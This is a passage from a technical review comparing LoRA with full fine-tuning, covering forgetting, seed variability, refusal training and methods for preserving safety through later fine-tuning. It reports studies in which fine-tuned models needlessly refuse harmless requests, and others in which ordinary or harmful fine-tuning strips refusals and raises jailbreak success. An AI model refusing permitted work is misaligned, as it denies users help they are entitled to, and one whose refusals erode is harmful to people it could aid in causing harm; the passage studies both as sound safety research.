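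The studies also measured different kinds of forgetting. Loss on Wikipedia text doesn't measure whether a model still follows instructions or answers in the required form, both of which affect PEFT-Arena's general score. LoRA could disturb text prediction less while OFT better preserves how the model answers questions. Running PEFT-Arena's tests on Li and colleagues' tuned models would be a fairly easy way to check. Neither study measured refusals, so harmful requests would need to be added to the tests.

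For now, tuned LoRA is the better-supported default for retention, and the evidence against PiSSA is the clearest of any method. OFT is still worth testing against LoRA for long training on reasoning data, provided the developer sets LoRA's learning rate separately.

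## How repeatable the results are across seeds and settings

PEFT-Arena's comparison uses single runs. Such a comparison is less trustworthy the more the scores vary when someone repeats a recipe with a new seed or changes a setting that should make little difference.

Between about 2019 and 2021, fine-tuning could succeed or fail depending on the seed. On small datasets, some runs of BERT-large did no better than always giving the most common answer, so researchers often restarted several times and kept the best model. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, which covered 2,100 runs, attributed the variation about equally to the order of the data and the random starting values of the new output layer.

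### Why BERT runs failed

In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow rejected the two usual explanations for failed fine-tuning runs, forgetting and a shortage of data. The failed models had become worse at predicting Wikipedia text, but their loss on the new task was still about 0.69, the loss from giving each of two answers a probability of 50%. They had learned almost nothing new, so forgetting looks like a side effect of the failure.

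To test the effect of dataset size, researchers cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each and trained with 25 seeds. After three epochs, many more runs failed than with the full data. Nearly all the extra failures disappeared when they trained for as many steps as on the full data, so the main cause was too few training steps. Average accuracy was still lower than with the full data.

In a failed run, the gradients in BERT's lower layers stayed close to zero, so only the top layers changed much. These vanishing gradients were partly due to a flaw in the optimiser. Adam's running averages start at zero and are too low at first. The average of squared gradients takes longest to catch up, and Adam divides each step by its square root, so the early steps are too large. Standard Adam corrects this by multiplying the learning rate at step $t$ by

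$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}$$

where $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$ are the shares of the two old averages that Adam keeps at each step. The factor is 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. The version of Adam in common use for BERT omitted it, which made the tenth step more than six times too large. In a long run the error fades, but three epochs on RTE, a dataset of 2,491 sentence pairs, take only about 470 steps. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* also identified the missing correction as a primary cause of instability, after training with 50 seeds on each of four small datasets.

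Mosbach and colleagues therefore recommended restoring the correction, keeping the learning rate small, and training for 20 epochs instead of three.

### Mixout

Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, had already proposed a remedy based on regularisation. Dropout temporarily sets random weights to zero, which pulls a fine-tuned model away from its pretrained weights. Mixout temporarily resets them to their pretrained values instead. At each training step it picks each neuron with probability $p$ and resets all the weights leading out of it. If a weight's pretrained value is $w^0$ and its current value is $w$, the network uses

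$$\tilde w = \begin{cases} w^0 & \text{with probability } p \\[4pt] \dfrac{w - p\,w^0}{1-p} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second line keeps the average equal to $w$. For example, if $w^0$ is 1.0, $w$ is 1.2 and $p$ is 0.8, the network uses 1.0 on 80% of steps and 2.0 on the rest. The further a weight moves from its pretrained value, the more it swings from step to step, and these swings usually raise the loss. If the loss curves upwards by at least $m$ in every direction, its expected value under Mixout is at least

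$$\mathcal{L}(w) + \frac{mp}{2(1-p)}\lVert w - w^0\rVert^2$$

which is the loss plus a penalty of the same form as $L^2$-SP. Real networks don't meet that condition, so the formula is only a rough guide.

On CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognise grammatical sentences, seven of 20 runs failed with the usual recipe, six with an $L^2$-SP penalty and one with Mixout at $p = 0.7$. Mixout raised the average score from 38.8 to 57.4 by making good runs more common, though the best score fell slightly, from 63.3 to 62.1. On SST-2, a much larger dataset, adding Mixout and a weight penalty made almost no difference.

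Mosbach and colleagues compared the remedies over 25 seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the score on each task: accuracy on RTE, F1 on MRPC (recognising paraphrases) and a correlation, multiplied by 100, on CoLA.

| Recipe | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 3 epochs | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 45.6 ± 25.6 |
| Mixout | 65.3 ± 7.9 | 87.8 ± 3.8 | 51.9 ± 20.9 |
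| Bias correction, 20 epochs | 67.3 ± 2.7 | 90.3 ± 0.8 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

Longer training with the correction was the most repeatable on all three tasks. The table's Mixout scores match a setting that Lee and colleagues combined with a weight penalty, which is slightly unfair to Mixout because they got a better average on CoLA without the penalty. The original recipe's small spread on RTE is also misleading. Its average is below the 53% from always giving the more common answer, so many of its runs were consistently bad.

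Some variation remained even when every run reached nearly zero training loss, because models that fit the training data equally well still differed on new examples. Mosbach and colleagues also distinguish variation in overall accuracy from the kind of disagreement on individual questions that Du and Nguyen describe. If $A$ is the random training process and $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the two quantities are

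$$\mathrm{Var}_A\big[\mathbb{E}_x[c]\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_A[c]\big]$$

Repeatability across seeds can be measured by the variance of overall accuracy or by the average variance on a single question. Suppose every new seed has an independent 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. Accuracy then has a standard deviation of only 1.3 points, even though the model often gets a given question right with one seed and wrong with another. Similarly, two models could have the same refusal rate but comply with different harmful requests.

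### Seeds in current models

Two of the causes of instability found in BERT fine-tuning are now mostly gone. Standard versions of Adam include bias correction, and a model that generates its answers as text needs no new output layer. Short runs and badly chosen learning rates are still common, though, and results can still differ a lot between runs.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used rank-32 LoRA to teach mixture-of-experts models with 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Accuracy didn't improve, so they built five more training datasets to try to fix this. They then retrained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or recipe. The lowest-scoring run also failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the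 time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. All three models reasoned in Greek, so this behaviour was repeatable across the seeds tested.

If the standard deviation across seeds is $\sigma$, the number of seeds per method needed to detect a true difference $\Delta$ is about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

for a 5% significance test that succeeds 90% of the time. With their estimate of 4.4 points for $\sigma$, detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take 11 seeds per method, and detecting one of 3.2 points would take 40. These numbers are rough, because with three runs a 95% interval for $\sigma$, assuming normally distributed scores, would run from about 2 to 28 points.

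Poor training data can make the seed matter more. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that when Llama-2 was trained with 40% of the labels deliberately flipped, the seed could determine whether the model stayed accurate or collapsed. Developers also can't rely on a single good seed, since *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* found that none, including the popular choice of 42, was consistently better across tasks.

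### Fifteen seeds for each method

Alderete and colleagues ran enough seeds to compare LoRA and full fine-tuning properly, though on small models. They trained classifiers with 400 million parameters on 29,095 examples to label prompts as safe or unsafe. The main comparison used an encoder, a model like BERT that reads the whole prompt at once, with 15 seeds per method. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on safe prompts and accuracy on unsafe ones.

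The question was whether the methods were equally good, which an ordinary significance test can't establish. A non-significant difference means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. For example, suppose full fine-tuning led by 2.06 points with three seeds per method, and the standard deviations were 1.99 points for LoRA and 0.39 for full fine-tuning. The 95% confidence interval for the lead would run from about −1.2 to 5.3 points, so the difference wouldn't be significant even though full fine-tuning could be 5 points better.

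In an equivalence test, researchers first choose the largest difference they are willing to ignore. Alderete and colleagues chose 2 points before any run, about twice the standard error of one model's score on their 1,709 test prompts. They then tested two claims, that full fine-tuning was at least 2 points better and that LoRA was at least 2 points better. Rejecting both at the 5% level shows equivalence within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and 2. For 15 seeds per method, the interval is

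$$d \pm 1.70\sqrt{\frac{s_L^2+s_F^2}{15}}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the averages, and $s_L$ and $s_F$ are the standard deviations for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

LoRA averaged 82.57% with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, and full fine-tuning averaged 84.63% with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The standard deviations are given in the example above. The interval for full fine-tuning's lead was 1.17 to 2.95 points. It excludes zero, so full fine-tuning was ahead, but it crosses the margin, so the equivalence test was inconclusive. With a margin of 3 points, the same results would have counted as equivalent, so researchers have to fix the margin in advance.

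In a follow-up test of six learning rates per method on separate validation data, both LoRA and full fine-tuning did best at a quarter of the original rate. With 15 new runs per method at that rate, each using a different seed, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. The interval for LoRA's lead was 0.00 to 0.75 points, well inside the margin. LoRA's standard deviation fell from 1.99 to 0.65 points, which means much of its apparent instability came from a learning rate that was too high. The standard deviation for full fine-tuning rose slightly, to about 0.6 points.

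These runs used a LoRA scaling factor of 16, eight times that of Biderman and colleagues. Chen and colleagues' theory implies that a larger factor needs a lower learning rate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also trained at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, with a factor of 2 if they used the standard scaling. They didn't report whether a lower rate would have prevented their weak run.

The result covers one encoder and one dataset. Alderete and colleagues didn't run the same search on a matching decoder, which generates text as chat models do. There, full fine-tuning scored 2.65 to 2.75 points higher when the models learned only the label. Equivalence within 2 points also allows small differences. *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which they cite, used 10 to 20 seeds and found LoRA 0.7 to 1.9 points behind full fine-tuning on tasks with more than 1,000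 examples.

### The form of the answer

The gap on the decoder also depended on what the model learned to produce. The averages below are over 15 seeds, or over nine when the model also learned to write a reason.

| Training target | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Label from a new output layer | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| Label written as a word | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Label, then a one-sentence reason | 82.7% | 82.6% |

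Adding a reason after the label closed LoRA's deficit, although Alderete and colleagues had expected the harder targets to widen it. Because the reason comes after the label, it can't influence the model's decision during testing and must help through training. A fixed sentence of similar length gave no benefit, while reasons taken from other prompts with the same label kept 60% of the gain. Part of LoRA's 4.0-point gain may come from a weak baseline, because halving the learning rate raised the label-only model's score by 1.67 points.

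Small changes to the test can also change which method scores higher. On the decoder, putting the prompts in capitals moved LoRA from 2.77 points behind full fine-tuning to 2.88 points ahead. On the encoder, full fine-tuning's lead stayed between 2.03 and 2.21 points when spaces and quotation marks were changed.

Seeds had a far larger effect on some behaviour than on accuracy. On harmless prompts that look harmful, the standard deviation in the share that a model flagged as unsafe reached 13 to 18 points, compared with about 1.5 points for accuracy on the main test. A developer who repeated only the main test would think the recipe much more repeatable than it is. (Emergent misalignment can vary between seeds too.)

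### What published comparisons document

Li and colleagues reviewed papers behind the methods in Hugging Face's PEFT library and found 64 that compared a new method with a trained baseline. They checked each paper for four controls and counted a control as documented if at least one main comparison used it.

| Control | Documented | Clearly not met | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable data, training, adapted layers and size | 25 | 10 | 29 |
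| Repeated training, with the variation reported | 9 | 5 | 50 |
| Learning rate selected separately for each method | 7 | 4 | 53 |
| Learning rates tried for both methods stated | 13 | 0 | 51 |

No comparison met all four controls, although the standards were not especially strict. Two runs per method were enough for the second control, and three learning rates were enough for the third. "Unclear" means that the paper didn't provide enough evidence, so the researchers may still have taken the step. The review relied partly on AI tools, and the library isn't a representative sample of PEFT research. *Learning Rate Matters* separately surveyed 64 LoRA papers, using different definitions, and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate.

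These gaps make small leads hard to trust, though they don't show that any particular ranking is wrong. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, the formula above gives about 21 seeds per method to detect a true difference of 1 point, and about three to detect a difference of 3 points. The ten tuned methods in *Learning Rate Matters* were within 3 points of each other on Qwen3-0.6B, with three runs each, so their order there is weak evidence of which is better. PiSSA's greater forgetting is better established. In Li and colleagues' tuned runs of Llama on code, the difference between PiSSA and LoRA was more than 40 times either method's standard deviation across seeds.

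## Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests with LoRA or with all weights

Most of the experiments so far measure what a model loses while it learns a new skill. That skill can also be refusing harmful requests. Developers teach it through SFT, by training a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. This training can reduce the model's reasoning or general ability, a loss called the *safety tax*.

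The tax can be large in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Learning to reason often weakens a model's refusals, so developers add safety training afterwards. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from the reasoning model s1.1-7B. It responded safely to 38.3% of harmful requests, averaged over three tests. Full fine-tuning on 1,000 refusals raised this to 99.5%, but average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%.

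### Rank-1 updates to reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, argue that LoRA avoids most of the tax. Other researchers had found that a few directions in a model's activations largely control refusal, so a low-rank update might be enough to teach it. Full fine-tuning changes far more than that. In a 14-billion-parameter model, its weight changes had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. (Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so strengths of 10, 5 and 5 give 1.5.)

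The experiments used three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, two built on Qwen (7 and 14 billion parameters) and one on Llama (8 billion). The models were fine-tuned on DirectRefusal, a dataset in which every answer consists of the thought "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal. Full fine-tuning ran for five epochs and LoRA for ten, with LoRA applied at rank 1 to the feedforward layers only.

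They tested each model after every epoch. The safety tests were StrongREJECT, with 310 requests that violate usage policies, and BeaverTails, which covers 14 kinds of harm. The reasoning tests were AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (advanced science) and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. In their plots, full fine-tuning made all three models much safer but less accurate. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their accuracy close to the original. The 7-billion-parameter model became more accurate, while the 14-billion-parameter model lost a little accuracy on programming and the Llama model lost a little on AIME.

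Using the 14-billion model, they then looked for the smallest update that works:

- **Rank.** Rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and accuracy on AIME, and nearly the best on GPQA.
- **Type of layer.** Adapting the attention layers as well brought no clear benefit. Adapting only the up-projection, one of the three matrices in each feedforward block, did at least as well on most tests as adapting all three.
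- **Depth.** Adapting layers 17 to 32 of the model's 48 worked as well as adapting all of them on AIME and GPQA, and slightly less well on programming. Sixteen early or late layers did worse.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, found a similar pattern by copying weights from a safety-trained model into the matching model without that training. In one pair, copying the feedforward weights restored 17 to 27 refusals out of 30, depending on the test, while copying the attention weights restored 2 to 10. The most useful group of feedforward layers was always layers 8 to 11, about a third of the way through these models. These layers overlap only partly with the best layers in the LoRA experiment.

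The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning is less convincing than the ablations, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for both methods. Joshi and colleagues saw heavy forgetting under full fine-tuning at that rate, and LoRA usually needs about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have taught the refusals with less damage.

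Some of the apparent loss of reasoning may also be needless refusal. The standard software for the programming tests starts the model's answer with a phrase that introduces a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the phrase because it made the fully fine-tuned model write code when it would otherwise often refuse. They suspect that this phrase explains why an earlier study found unusually high programming scores after full fine-tuning. If so, the model could still program but often refused to. This would be just as unhelpful to a user, but adding a few harmless requests to the training data might fix it.

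### Why low rank might protect the old task

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also analyse a linear model whose old and new tasks use separate input directions. Inputs for the new task carry a signal of size $s$ along its own directions and noise of size $\sigma$ along all the others. The average error on the new task is

$$s^2\lVert W_{new} - \Theta_{new}\rVert_F^2 + \sigma^2\lVert W_{rest}\rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $W_{new}$ is the part of the weights that acts on the new task's directions, and $\Theta_{new}$ is its ideal value. $W_{rest}$ is everything else, including the weights for the old task. These respond only to noise in the new data, so the error is lowest when they are zero. Full fine-tuning, if it runs until the error stops falling, therefore erases the old task.

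LoRA has too little rank to do this. Under the paper's conditions, it spends its rank on the new task first, and any surplus rank $\Delta$ removes the strongest components of the old one. The loss on the old task is then at most about

$$C\,\frac{\Delta}{d_{old}}$$

where $C$ is the loss from forgetting the task completely and $d_{old}$ is the stable rank of its weights. With a surplus of 3, the model loses at most 3% of $C$ if $d_{old}$ is 100, but up to 75% if it is 4. LoRA should therefore work best when the new task is simple and the old ability is complex, which plausibly describes refusal and reasoning.

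The result for full fine-tuning depends heavily on training to the end. If $s$ is 1, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.1, each step multiplies the remaining error in $W_{new}$ by 0.8 and the old task's weights by 0.998. After 20 steps, full fine-tuning has learned 99% of the new weights and kept 96% of the old ones. Even in this model, a developer could avoid most of the tax by stopping full fine-tuning early.

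To test the theory, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, to refuse harmful requests. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off, and they suggest that following instructions is a less complex ability than reasoning. The model was also much smaller than the others, and LoRA has worked well on larger chat models.

### Training on 4,000 jailbreaks

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained chat models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts. They used SFT on safe answers and, separately, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the safe answer over an unsafe one. They trained LoRA on safety data only, but for full fine-tuning they also tried mixing in 12,000 general examples.

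In the table, attack success is the share of prompts from the WildJailbreak test that received an unsafe answer. MMLU tests general knowledge and MATH-500 tests mathematics.

| Model and training | Attack success | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| SFT, full, safety data | 0.1% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| SFT, full, mixed data | 16.3% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
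| SFT, LoRA | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| DPO, full, safety data | 16.0% | 70.0% | 66.4% |
| DPO, full, mixed data | 30.0% | 70.5% | 69.2% |
| DPO, LoRA | 29.4% | 70.2% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| SFT, full, safety data | 0.1% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| SFT, full, mixed data | 15.3% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| SFT, LoRA | 0.5% | 53.5% | 45.6% |

With SFT on Qwen, LoRA beat full fine-tuning on mixed data in all three columns. The SFT result on Llama is stronger evidence for LoRA, because LoRA and full fine-tuning on safety data both brought attack success close to zero, but only full fine-tuning made the model much worse at mathematics. With DPO on Qwen, LoRA preserved more mathematical ability than full fine-tuning on safety data but stopped far fewer attacks, so the model may simply have learned less with LoRA.

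Some models still lost capability when trained with LoRA. After SFT with LoRA, Mistral-7B's MMLU score fell from 56.8% to 53.4%, and Qwen2.5-14B's MATH-500 score fell from 74.8% to 71.0%. Rank 16 worked best for the 14-billion-parameter model, and very low ranks tended to cause slightly larger losses. Xue and Mirzasoleiman, by contrast, found that rank 1 was enough.

Llama's MMLU score of 9.3% is well below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options, so lost knowledge alone can't explain it. The scoring program checks whether the answer starts with the correct letter, so a refusal counts as wrong. Mou and colleagues read some of the outputs and found that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests.

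Mou and colleagues used learning rates of $10^{-6}$ for full fine-tuning and $10^{-5}$ for LoRA, a fairer ratio than Xue and Mirzasoleiman's. They write that higher rates caused forgetting in full fine-tuning, but don't report a sweep or compare whole frontiers. Full fine-tuning may also have gone on too long. Xie and colleagues raised average safety from 38.3% to 89.3% with just ten DirectRefusal examples, while Mou and colleagues trained on 4,000 examples for three epochs. An earlier checkpoint might have been nearly as safe and kept more of its mathematical ability.

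### The orthogonal-subspace explanation

Mou and colleagues explain LoRA's advantage by the input directions that its update uses. Let $V_0$ hold the strongest input directions of an original weight matrix, and $V_\Delta$ those of the change made by safety training. They argue that the change leaves existing abilities alone if

$$V_\Delta^\top V_0 \approx 0$$

which means that every direction in one set is nearly at right angles to every direction in the other. Suppose a layer mainly uses the input directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the safety update responds only to (0, 0, 1). The input (2, 1, 0) then produces the same output as before.

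They compared the eight strongest directions in each set. Even in the matrices with the most overlap, the largest cosine was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA's weight changes were larger in most layers, so the size of the update doesn't explain why it did less damage. LoRA also changed the model's activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless requests, and changed them more on jailbreaks. When they trained LoRA on finance or code instead, its update overlapped more with the original directions and did more damage.

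The activation measurements are good evidence that LoRA's update was selective, but the cosines are weaker evidence. Eight directions are a small part of a layer with 4096 inputs, and an update could overlap with none of them and still affect many ordinary requests. Chance alone would also produce low overlap. If the directions were random, the largest of the roughly 14,000 cosines in a model like Llama-3.1-8B would be about 0.06.

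Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the idea more directly by reducing the overlap. Penalising overlap during LoRA training made no significant difference. Removing the part of the finished update along the 64 strongest original directions made the model less safe, so that part had contributed to safety. After they scaled up the remainder to compensate, the trade-off improved on AIME and GPQA, improved slightly on one programming test and got slightly worse on the other. If overlap were the main cause of the safety tax, reducing it should have helped more consistently.

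The intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues describe are a further difficulty, because they too are nearly orthogonal to the original directions, yet they cause forgetting. A new direction is harmless only if ordinary inputs rarely activate it or if it has little effect on them, and being orthogonal to the strongest original directions doesn't guarantee either condition.

### Refusals in the model's own words

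Xie and colleagues attribute the tax to the training data. Another model or a person usually writes the refusals, which may be quite unlike the target model's own answers. In their method, DGR, the target model rewrites each refusal and its reasoning in its own words before training. The table shows the results for s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal. The LoRA runs used QLoRA, which saves memory by storing the frozen weights at four bits each.

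| Training | Average reasoning accuracy | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| Full, original refusals | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| Full, rewritten refusals | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| LoRA, original refusals | 58.0% | 38.3% |
| LoRA, rewritten refusals | 59.2% | 98.7% |

Rewriting the data removed most of the tax from full fine-tuning, so low rank isn't the only way to reduce it. This fits the argument that models forget less when they learn from their own outputs. LoRA with rewritten data did best, but that is weak evidence about the effect of rank, because LoRA's learning rate was a fifth of the rate for full fine-tuning.

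LoRA on the original refusals had no effect on safety, which seems to contradict Xue and Mirzasoleiman. They used a learning rate five times as high, so the rate in this run may have been too low. It is less clear why the same settings worked so well on the rewritten refusals. Perhaps the model needed only a small update to give refusals in its own words.

That would fit *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026), which argues that reasoning training suppresses refusals without removing them. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the prompt, without any training, cut one reasoning model's harmful answers on a safety test from 29% to 1%, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 88% to 77%.

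### Needless refusals and less obvious harm

Neither LoRA paper establishes how often its models refuse harmless requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's safety tests use harmful requests, and Mou and colleagues checked for needless refusals only by reading outputs. A model that refused any request mentioning weapons could score well on every test in both papers, because mathematics and programming problems seldom mention weapons.

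Xie and colleagues measured how often a model still answers harmless requests after full fine-tuning, using XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The original model answered all of them, but after training on DirectRefusal it answered only 49.8%. After training on R1-ACT, a dataset that also teaches the model to recognise harmless requests, it answered 81.2%. When they trained it on ten R1-ACT examples that were all harmful, it answered 43.8%.

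LoRA may well have the same problem. When Zong and colleagues copied the feedforward weights that restored refusals in one model pair, the model also refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts. Copying the attention weights caused none of these refusals. Alderete and colleagues' small safety classifiers flagged 27% to 66% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts as unsafe, regardless of how they were trained. An 8-billion-parameter model that they prompted without further training flagged 2% to 3%.

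A model can also score well on some safety tests but be less safe on others. After full fine-tuning on R1-ACT, s1.1-7B averaged 98.4% on the three main safety tests but still gave harmful answers to 40.0% of BeaverTails prompts. A different model judged the BeaverTails answers, which may account for some of the difference. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both were fully safe when the harmful request was explicit, but less reliable when they had to infer it from fragments of a long text. They also refused more than a third of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

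## Keeping safe behaviour through later fine-tuning

Most developers fine-tune chat models for purposes unrelated to safety, using data such as maths problems or customer emails. A model that refused harmful requests before this training can still lose some of its safe behaviour. In 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* by Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave the first prominent demonstration of this. Training on deliberately harmful examples quickly removes refusals, as expected, but they found that harmless data could weaken refusals too.

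The SFT loss on harmless data doesn't penalise a model that stops refusing harmful requests. Almost every answer in instruction data also starts by doing what the user asked, which may teach the model to start that way whatever the request.

More recent evidence is mixed. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) fine-tuned five chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, then sent them 300 harmful requests. The share of harmful answers rose in all five, most in Phi-3.5-mini, from 1.4% to 29.0%.

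Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, used LoRA to train four Llama and Qwen chat models on harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts after every epoch. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two epochs, then less common. By the fifth epoch, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training, Qwen3-4B was safer, and only Llama-3.2-1B was less safe on average. Nobody has yet explained the recovery. A developer who stops after one epoch may therefore see a loss of safety that longer training would have reversed.

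### Projecting the update

One kind of protection restricts the directions in which a LoRA update can change the model. The basic operation is projection, which splits an update $d$ into a part along a chosen direction $v$ (of length 1) and a part at right angles to it:

$$d = (d \cdot v)\,v + \big(d - (d \cdot v)\,v\big)$$

If $d$ is (3, 4) and $v$ is (1, 0), the part of $d$ along $v$ is (3, 0) and the rest is (0, 4). Some methods keep the part along $v$ and others keep the rest, because they use different kinds of direction for $v$.

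**Safe LoRA** (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) keeps the part of the update along $v$. It estimates this direction as the chat model's weights minus those of the base model, which has had only pretraining. The difference is the change that alignment training made, and Safe LoRA treats further movement along it as harmless. After ordinary LoRA training, it compares each layer's update with its projection onto $v$ and substitutes the projection only if the two are too dissimilar. In the example, the cosine between (3, 4) and (3, 0) is 0.6, so Safe LoRA would replace the update with (3, 0) if the threshold were 0.7 but keep (3, 4) if it were 0.5.

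This requires no extra data or training, but developers need the weights of both models. The direction also reflects more than safety, because the same training taught the chat model to follow instructions.

**SaLoRA**, which Li, Si and colleagues introduced in 2025, stops a LoRA adapter from adding anything to a layer's output along the features involved in safe behaviour, and keeps only the part at right angles to them. The method identifies these features from the model's activations on harmful prompts. If they lie along (1, 0) and the adapter would add (3, 4) to the layer's output, it adds (0, 4) instead.

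**GuardSpace**, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, also removes the part linked to safety, but on the input side of each layer. The adapter can change the output however it likes, provided that it doesn't respond to the inputs that harmful prompts produce. The method has three steps:

1. Run a few hundred harmful prompts through the original model and record the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix $X$.
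2. Compute $C = XX^\top$ and find its eigenvectors. An eigenvalue of zero means that the harmful prompts never produced any input along that direction.
3. Collect the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues in a matrix $\hat Q$, and form the projector $P = \hat Q \hat Q^\top$.

The layer then uses $BAP$ in place of LoRA's $BA$. Since $PX = 0$, the adapter adds nothing to the output for the recorded inputs, no matter how training changes $A$ and $B$.

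Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and two harmful prompts produce the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0). Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the adapter has learned the update (3, 4), the projector turns it into (0, 4). This reduces the change in output from 6 to 0 on the harmful input (2, 0), and from 7 to 4 on a maths question with the input (1, 1). The projection therefore restricts learning on harmless questions that use the same directions as harmful ones.

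The guarantee is probably only approximate. In a layer with 4096 inputs, 4096 independent vectors fill every direction and leave none free for the update, and 520 prompts of 20 tokens each supply more than 10,000 vectors. The method therefore probably has to treat very small eigenvalues as zero. If $X$ covers only the prompts, the guarantee also stops at the first token of the answer, because each token the model writes produces new inputs. This may still protect most refusals, since the first few words often determine whether a model refuses. The protection extends to new harmful prompts only as far as they resemble the recorded ones.

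GuardSpace also sets where the adapter starts. It ranks the components of $WC$ by strength and trains the 128 weakest, on the assumption that these matter least for safe behaviour. MiLoRA is similar but ranks the components of $W$ alone.

### Results for the projection methods

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Before training, 2.4% of its answers to harmful prompts were unsafe. Plain LoRA raised this to 8.8% and GuardSpace to 2.8%. Maths accuracy rose from 13.8% to 24.6% with LoRA and 26.0% with GuardSpace, though GuardSpace used rank 128 and LoRA rank 8. Safe LoRA had the same two scores as plain LoRA, so its projection apparently made no difference here. AsFT, a related method that penalises movement away from the alignment direction during training, had the lowest unsafe rate after training, at 2.4%, and 23.2% accuracy. The unsafe rates suggest a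 test of 250 prompts, in which case AsFT and GuardSpace differ by one unsafe answer.

GuardSpace's advantage was much clearer in the paper's main experiments, where a tenth of the training examples were unsafe. Most of that advantage came from the projector. Removing it raised unsafe answers from 3.6% to 52.0%, close to plain LoRA's 56.0%, while replacing the special starting values with LoRA's usual ones raised them only to 5.2%. Unsafe answers also fell from 24.8% when the projector used 120 recorded prompts to roughly 4 to 6% when it used more than 220.

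Zhang and colleagues left SaLoRA out of these comparisons because their attempt to reproduce it gave worse results than any of the other methods. It did better in a later test on harmless data, described below.

### A KL penalty that follows a safety score

Goel and colleagues let the update move in any direction but penalise changes in the model's outputs. A fixed KL penalty has to be strong enough to prevent harm on the riskiest examples, which makes it stronger than necessary on all the others. Their penalty varies with a safety score, $s_t$, which runs from 0 for a batch of training examples that looks safe to 1 for one that looks harmful. The loss at step $t$ is

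$$\mathcal{L}_t = (1-\beta_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{SFT} + \beta_t\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}$$

$$\beta_t = \beta_{min} + (\beta_{max} - \beta_{min})\,s_t$$

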